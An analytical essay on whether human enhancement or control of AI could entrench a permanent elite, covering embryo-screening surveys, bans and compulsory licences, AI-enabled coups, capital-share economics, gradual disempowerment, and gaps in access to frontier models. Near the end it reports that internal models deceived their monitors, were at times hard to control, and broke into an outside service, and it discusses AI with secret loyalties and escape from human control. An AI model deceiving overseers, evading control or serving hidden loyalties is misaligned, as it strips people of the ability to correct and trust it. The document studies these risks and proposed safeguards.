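People seem less opposed to enhancement when it works by selecting embryos and the benefit is concrete. In 2023 Michelle Meyer and colleagues reported on a survey of more than 6,800 Americans about a free, safe service that would raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3 percent to 5 percent. About 38 percent said they would probably use embryo screening for this, and 28 percent said the same of gene editing. Younger people and those with degrees were more willing, so if respondents acted on their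 answers, uptake would be unequal even for a free service.

Polls about a product people have never seen are weak evidence of what they would buy. People were much more hostile to IVF before the first IVF baby was born in 1978 than afterward.

### Bans, public provision and compulsory licences

Sparrow suggests that a society could ban enhancements that people can't update, because most citizens might prefer a world in which nobody had them. He argues that such bans could work, because surgeons, doctors and pharmacists already need licences and governments can refuse to pay for the research.

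The main weakness of a ban is that it stops only people who can't get around it. British clinics, for example, are not allowed to select embryos by polygenic score, but in December 2025 The Guardian reported that some patients were using data-protection law to obtain their embryos' raw genetic data, then sending it to Herasight in the United States for ranking. A national ban on brain surgery would be easier to enforce, but the rich could travel for that too, and judging by the Indian figures, some countries might welcome them. Another danger is that a ban introduced after the first enhanced generation would protect that generation's lead.

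In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, the sociologist James Hughes proposed that democratic governments make safe enhancements available to everyone through public health care. Humanity+ likewise suggests that social security could cover genetic enhancement, and also suggests progressive taxation.

One version, IVF with screening, might be affordable to provide. At $25,000 per attempt, one attempt for each of the roughly 3.6 million babies born in the United States every year would cost $90 billion, less than 2 percent of the country's health spending. But millions of fertile women might not want to go through IVF.

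Sparrow objects that a single version wouldn't be enough, because the state would have to upgrade everyone every few years to keep them near the frontier. If an implant cost $20,000 and lasted five years, supplying 270 million American adults would cost more than $1 trillion a year. The most likely failure is therefore that the public version falls behind while the rich pay for the latest one privately. Even an outdated public version would be far better than none, since a small gap gives an elite less power than a large one.

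Allen Buchanan is more hopeful because he thinks many enhancements would benefit people besides their users. In his 2011 book *Beyond Humanity?* he compares them to literacy and computers, which become more useful to each person as others acquire them. A government would then have a practical reason to subsidize enhancements that made its citizens more productive, as it already does with schooling. But a subsidy could be largely wasted if sellers raised their prices in response, or if the enhancement mostly helped people get ahead of others, an advantage that would disappear once everyone had it. The government would also have less reason to pay for enhancements if machines did most of the productive work.

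Buchanan and two colleagues proposed an international institute that would reward companies for widening access to innovations that spread too slowly. As a last resort it could issue compulsory licences, which let other manufacturers copy a patented product without the owner's consent, in return for compensation. Brazil used such a licence for the HIV drug efavirenz in 2007 and imported copies from India at less than a third of the price.

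A compulsory licence can fail because it gives permission to copy something but not the ability to make it. In October 2020 Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic. Scientists in South Africa set out to copy the vaccine without the company's help, and produced their first laboratory batches in early 2022. A licence would work well for a pill and might be unnecessary for an easily copied polygenic score. It would be much less useful for a brain implant that only a few hospitals knew how to install.

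## Power held through AI instead of enhanced bodies

An elite could hold most of the power that writers imagined for enhanced people without enhancing anyone. The passage by Kaczynski that Bill Joy reprinted described rulers with ordinary brains who had excellent machines, and the owners of algorithms that Harari describes don't need to be clever themselves. In late 2026, anyone with a bank card can pay for software that does hours of skilled work, while no brain implant yet improves a healthy person's thinking. Much of the worry about a lasting elite has therefore shifted to the people who control AI.

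### Whether a person with a thousand agents is enhanced

Vinge would have called computer users superhumanly intelligent only if their interface with the computer was intimate enough to make that reasonable. OpenAI's researchers are a good test case. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), more than two-thirds of them were running at least four agents at once by mid-October, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen. Each day, the agents did 5.7 eight-hour workdays of work per researcher, up from half a workday.

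The agents do a lot of extra work, but their connection with the user isn't intimate. Someone who divides an eight-hour day equally among sixteen agents can give each of them half an hour, but with a thousand agents, each gets about 29 seconds. The more agents people direct, the less they know about what each one is doing, so by Vinge's criterion a huge team of agents enhances its user less than a small one does.

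The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed a looser test in 1998, arguing that even a notebook can be part of someone's mind. Their example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember. The notebook counts because he always has it with him, finds things in it easily and trusts what he reads there without checking. A careful user can't yet trust agents that way, since OpenAI's failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October. If agents became reliable enough to trust without checking, they might pass this test, but by then the user might be contributing very little.

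People who direct agents are therefore more like employers than enhanced humans, and their power could be lost or inherited more quickly. An enhanced brain can't be transferred and dies with its owner, whereas agents work for whoever controls the account, the model and the computers. A supplier can cut them off within minutes, but an heir can also take over all of them at once, whatever the heir's own ability. A dynasty that ruled through AI wouldn't have to edit its children's genes or wait 25 years for them to grow up.

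### Rulers who no longer need people's help

In March 1920, right-wing troops occupied Berlin and Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled, and its supporters called a general strike. Civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to give him money, and the trains and power stations stopped. He gave up on the fifth day. Kapp had enough soldiers to take the capital, but he couldn't govern it without the cooperation of civil servants and workers.

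Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers and officials. A small group could then seize power illegally without many people's help, by a military coup or by staying in office after losing an election. The three worry most about AI systems that obey one leader instead of the law, loyalties that a developer secretly builds into a system before others adopt it, and powerful AI abilities that only a few people can use.

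Their argument doesn't depend on enhancement or strictly need a singularity. The AI would only have to be about as useful as the people it replaced, which is far short of superintelligence. A singularity would make the danger worse mainly by giving one project a large lead over everybody who might resist it.

A ruler wouldn't have to replace everyone with AI at once. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people full-time to watch a population of sixteen million, and relied on even more informers. A government with AI that could read every message might need only a small fraction of that staff, and it could choose them for their loyalty. But AI in 2026 is far better at office work than at guarding a building, so for now rulers could do without many of their officials but not their soldiers. That would have been enough for Wolfgang Kapp, whose 1920 coup in Germany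 had soldiers but failed partly because officials refused to cooperate.

Automation might also create opponents. Peter Turchin, who studies why societies become unstable, argues that impoverished workers rarely overthrow a government by themselves. They need leaders from a "counter-elite" of ambitious people whom the existing order has shut out, and AI threatens the jobs of the people who tend to become such leaders. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all had legal training. The number of lawyers per thousand people in the United States rose from 1.5 in 1970 to 4 in 2010, and Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 percent of legal work.

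That is a good reason to expect trouble during the transition, but it is less reassuring about what comes afterwards. Revolutions have usually needed both capable leaders and some government soldiers willing to stand aside or change sides. Turchin's unemployed lawyers would have a much harder time against a government whose forces could not defect or refuse to fight.

### What owners would gain if workers weren't needed

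An elite could also keep its position peacefully, by owning things. Scott Alexander discusses this possibility in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to an essay on the blog No Set Gauge. If AI did all the work, including starting companies, nobody could get rich through a good idea or a rare skill. Everyone would have equally good AI investment advisers, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate, and people would keep the share of the world's wealth that they had at the transition. If medicine also abolished ageing, the same individuals could stay on top forever.

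Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect a worse outcome, in which the gaps keep widening. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers, just as hammers need people to use them. Whenever the rich accumulated more capital, its returns fell and wages rose. But robots that can do everything people do wouldn't need workers, so accumulating more of them need not lower returns or raise wages.

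The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which came up earlier as a measure of whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computers. Here it measures how easily capital can replace labour. In this invented example, capital starts with a third of national income and the number of workers stays the same:

| Capital per worker | Capital's share, σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
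| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 5% | 33% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 33% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 33% | 98% |

Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates that found σ has been low in the American economy. They expect full automation to push it above 1. Workers wouldn't necessarily become poorer in absolute terms. In the last column, a hundredfold increase in capital multiplies total output by 16 and wages by 4. But nearly all the new income goes to the owners of capital, and ownership is very unequal.

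The Gini index rises from zero to one as inequality grows. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for share ownership. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all. About half of what the poorer half own is property, typically their homes, which does not help build robots or run data centres. Trammell and Patel calculate that if everyone saved equally and earned the same return, the index for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest income inequality on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014.

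They don't expect equal saving or equal returns. If one family's fortune grows by 7 percent a year and another's by 5 percent, the ratio between them increases 6.6-fold in a century. In the earlier model of a leader and a follower, the ratio stayed constant because both grew exponentially at the same rate. A lasting difference in rates makes the ratio grow exponentially, even without a singularity.

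One reason to expect such a difference, according to Trammell and Patel, is that the fastest-growing companies increasingly stay private, so only large investors can buy into them. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19 percent when Trammell and Patel wrote. Their point is now somewhat weaker for AI, because Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, these shares fell below their original price in November 2026. Small investors can now own part of a leading AI company, but they missed most of its growth so far.

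Poor countries could lose even more than poor people in rich countries. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest because they could import machines and have underused workers operate them. Trammell and Patel expect that if machines no longer need workers, countries' incomes will stay roughly in proportion to the capital they start with.

### The economists' objections

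Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share may rise to perhaps 60 or 70 percent. He doubts that it will approach 100 percent, because that requires one of two extreme conditions: either people no longer have even a comparative advantage at any task in the economy, or capital keeps accumulating forever.

Capital can accumulate forever only if it always earns more than savers require, after the cost of replacing worn-out or obsolete equipment. Albrecht puts that required return at 3 to 5 percent a year. Suppose the return on robots, before replacement costs, falls toward 15 percent as more are built but never goes below it. If savers want 4 percent and 8 percent of the equipment has to be replaced each year, robots need to earn 12 percent, so people keep buying more. If AI improves so fast that machines lose 15 percent of their value in a year, robots need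 to earn 19 percent, and accumulation eventually stops.

The rapid progress that makes robots good at replacing people also makes them obsolete, but this obsolescence depends on progress continuing at that pace. If AI technology matured, depreciation would fall, and capital could start piling up again when robots were already very good at replacing workers. Albrecht's argument therefore gives more reason to think the extreme outcome may take a long time than to think it won't happen.

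The dispute matters most for taxes. Trammell and Patel think a worldwide, highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to contain inequality. Albrecht replies that workers would pay for much of it as long as employers still needed them. If savers insist on a 4 percent return after tax, and the tax takes half, investments have to earn 8 percent before tax. People invest less until capital is scarce enough to earn that much. Workers then have fewer machines, so they produce less and their wages fall. If the return on capital falls only slowly as capital accumulates, investment has to shrink a great deal before the return doubles.

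If both are right, a tax on capital would hurt workers most while their labour still gave them the leverage to demand it. By the time the tax could no longer hurt them, their votes might be their only leverage.

Alexander thinks voters may be able to prevent a permanent divide in wealth. Of his eight reasons to doubt that such a divide will last, the one he finds "pretty likely" is that governments will intervene, since voters who tolerate billionaires for the sake of economic growth may not tolerate them once they are immortal and unemployed. He also says several kinds of inequality may exist at once. If investments returned a thousandfold in the first year, somebody who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later, while a friend who spent it all would have nothing. People alive at the start would also be enormously richer than anyone born centuries later, whether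 or not they began as billionaires.

Oil-producing countries show what can happen when a government's income doesn't depend on its people's work. Norway was a well-established democracy when prospectors found oil there in 1969, and it put much of the money into a fund for the whole country. Equatorial Guinea had been under Teodoro Obiang for more than a decade when its oil boom began in the 1990s. He is still president, and most of the population remains poor. Two countries are weak evidence, but they suggest that who holds power when the money arrives matters more than the money itself. Obiang still needs human soldiers, while people who own armed machines might not. The public can outvote and tax owners whose machines only make things, but that is much harder if the police and army are machines that obey the owners.

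### Owners who lose control of their systems

The best counter-argument is that no human elite would stay in charge for long. In an essay on who would own an automated economy, the AI researcher Beren Millidge considered a world in which people own all the capital at the start, AI does more and more of the work, and everything stays peaceful and legal. He compared this with the Industrial Revolution, which landowners entered with most of the capital and control of the political system, only to become minor players within one or two centuries. Millidge uses their decline to challenge the common assumption that humanity would live off its investments like an aristocracy.

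His explanation starts with the kind of capital the landowners held. Wealth had meant farmland, but the high returns were now in factories and railways. New people built these, often with a small loan and reinvested profits. Even if landowners had spread their money across the whole economy, they couldn't have bought shares in firms that didn't exist yet.

Landowners also could no longer collect almost everything their land produced. A landlord knew what a field would yield and could set the rent so that the tenant kept almost nothing. He did not know what a factory on the same site would earn, so the factory owner kept whatever it earned beyond the rent. Millidge expects human investors to find AI businesses at least as hard to understand as landlords found factories.

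If the original owners lose 1 percent of their share of the economy to newcomers in every round of investment, they have half of their original share left after 69 rounds and a tenth after 229. Millidge thinks that incumbents in real economies capture less than half of the new value, so their share would fall much faster. Rapid growth speeds up the decline further because the rounds get shorter. The owners could become far richer than they are today while their share of the economy shrank towards zero.

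But the people who displaced the landowners could own property and sue for it. As of 2026, AI systems can't legally own anything. As long as that is true, whatever today's owners lose goes to other people, who become a new elite. Trammell and Patel expect even this turnover to stop once the entrepreneurs are AI systems, which people can own and bequeath like other capital. Millidge accepts that companies have little economic reason to build AI agents that work for their own benefit. He thinks such agents would more likely appear by mistake, through malice, or because companies keep giving their systems a bit more autonomy.

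His argument about managers doesn't depend on property law. Shareholders own a company, but its managers know how it works and make nearly all the decisions. If AI systems ran a company faster than any person could follow, its owners might lose practical control of it while they still held all their shares.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument about governments and culture. They say institutions serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, voters and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to anybody's wishes, and each institution makes the others harder to correct. For example, AI companies could use their profits to influence the laws meant to restrain them. Institutions could stop serving people without anyone planning a takeover, and the people nominally in charge could lose control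 along with everyone else.

Some evidence already suggests that developers can't fully control their own systems. The news site Axios reported on November 24, 2026 that the most advanced internal models at Anthropic and OpenAI had given deceptive explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. IBTimes UK adds that sources described tests in which the systems were difficult or, at times, impossible to control. Axios relied on more than two dozen unnamed people, so outsiders can't tell how often this happened or how serious it was. Still, OpenAI had already admitted to one case in which its models broke into Hugging Face.

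A would-be ruler therefore has to choose between human soldiers, who may refuse to shoot, and AI, which the ruler must trust completely because no one else could stop it. This makes permanent rule by a human elite less likely, but it does little to help everyone else. Millidge expects the transition to last many decades or even centuries if AI advances slowly, which would leave time for several generations of very powerful owners.

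### Who had the best AI in late 2026

Evidence on access to AI is better than evidence on control of it, because companies publish release dates and prices. The evidence on access suggests several gaps between those who get AI first and everyone else.

The smallest is the delay between a company's chosen users and its paying customers. When Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in late October, only selected cybersecurity specialists could use it. It was then the highest-ranked model in the world, but Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that it led Claude Opus 5.5 by only one point, 59 to 58. Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on November 10, according to Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026), though consumers needed a subscription costing at least $100 a month. The previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, had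 gone from selected specialists to all paying subscribers in 13 days, according to Focus.ua's *Google показала найкращу ШІ-модель у світі, але її отримають не всі*.

A two-week head start can still matter for some purposes. Google gave cybersecurity specialists early access because a model that finds software flaws is most useful to whoever has it first. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world* reports that, according to Google, these first users quickly found previously unknown vulnerabilities.

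A longer gap separates the best public models from the best open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites a longer estimate from Epoch AI, which put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article also says that restrictions on chips and on copying from American models could widen the gap between Chinese and American models to nine months.

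The gaps can be converted into task lengths with METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. If a model that is some months behind on one test is equally far behind on METR's, they amount to this:

| Gap | Length | Leader's task length, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Selected users and subscribers, Gemini 4 Carbon | About 2 weeks | 1.1 |
| Best public model and best open one | 93 days | 1.8 |
| Best public model and best American open one | 177 days | 3.1 |
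| Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3 | 6 to 7 months | 3.2 to 3.8 |
| Possible future lag of Chinese models | 9 months | 5.7 |
| Companies' internal models and public ones | Unknown | Unknown |

None of the known gaps is nearly large enough for a decisive strategic advantage. But the multiples depend on the pace of progress as well as the lag. If AI improved ten times faster and open models stayed 93 days behind, the multiple of 1.8 would become about 350.

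The gap in the last row could be the most important. Business Today's *Stop training new models*, summarizing the Axios report, says that the companies' unreleased models are far more capable than their public ones, and that an Anthropic mathematician used one of them to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the closed models' scores earlier in private, so everyone outside may be further behind than his figures show.

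Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If a company did so, its customers would fall another day behind its staff every day, instead of trailing by a fixed delay. The motive would be safety, but the staff would end up with the same exclusive access that a power-hungry group would want. Rivals limit this danger as long as they keep releasing their own models. A government would remove that limit if it stopped every company from releasing new models but let them continue training.

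Money also creates a gap in how much AI people use. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day in October at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. An earlier OpenAI post put typical use at around $600 a day, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*. Meanwhile, OpenAI's Noam Brown boasted that $20 a month now buys a model that surpasses top human intelligence in some domains, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

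In a month with 21 working days, the median researcher's use comes to about $50,000, or 2,500 times the price of the subscription. That ratio somewhat overstates the difference, because a subscription may include more than $20 worth of use at list prices, and running its own models costs OpenAI less than it charges others. But the gap is still enormous, and the falling prices Kurzweil describes won't close it. If the price of AI work halves, the subscriber and the researcher can each buy twice as much, and the ratio between them stays the same.

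Spending 2,500 times as much doesn't produce 2,500 times the results. METR estimated that models at Anthropic, whose staff use AI just as heavily, were improving only about twice as fast as before. The researcher also has no personal power over the agents, because OpenAI pays for them and can take them away.

Release dates and prices also don't show who can change or withdraw a model. A subscriber may use the same model as the company that made it, but the company can retrain it, read its logs and close the subscriber's account. Users who get a model two weeks late and have no rights over it are in some ways more dependent than users who get one three months late but have their own copy. Few people can run such a copy, though. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's calculation that Kimi K3, an earlier version, takes up about 1.56 terabytes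 and typically needs 64 or more specialized chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top one. Open weights therefore protect universities, companies and governments from a supplier that cuts them off, but they do much less for a person with a laptop.

### Safeguards against concentrated control

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI to be able to refuse orders, as soldiers can. Developers would train their systems not to help anyone seize power illegally, and military systems would obey the law rather than any particular commander. In one respect this could work better than human conscience, because every copy of a system would refuse, whereas a plotter can usually find some willing soldiers. But anyone who can retrain the system can remove the refusal from every copy at once.

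For that reason they also propose checks on the developers. Independent auditors would look for hidden loyalties, companies would record how their leaders use the most powerful systems, and no single person could use those systems without oversight. Governments would buy from several suppliers so that a secret loyalty in one company's AI couldn't spread through a whole army. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic show that outside inspection is possible, but that a company can black out the most informative evidence.

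Alexander suggests the simpler step of having governments ask whether developers' published rules for their models require a model to side with its company or with the government when the two conflict. He thinks a polite letter from the White House could get the wording changed now, and that this could have enormous consequences later. Making models side with the government would protect people against a company's leaders, but it would help a president who wanted to stay in office illegally. A rule that AI must follow the law and the courts would be safer, though somebody has to decide what the law means when a president and a court disagree.

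Safeguards against misuse can also concentrate power. Keeping a dangerous model inside one company stops criminals from using it, but leaves a few people with an ability that nobody else can match or study. Releasing the model's weights lets others use and study it, including criminals, and can't be undone. One compromise under discussion, according to Business Today, is to offer the strongest systems only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. More people would benefit from the models, but the company would still decide which people.

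Millidge's remedy addresses machines that escape all human control. He would allow AI agents that carry out limited tasks, but not populations of AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves independently of any human purpose. Only people would pursue long-term goals. This would keep humans in control but wouldn't prevent a few people from holding all the power, since a dictator with perfectly obedient machines would meet his conditions as well as a democracy would.
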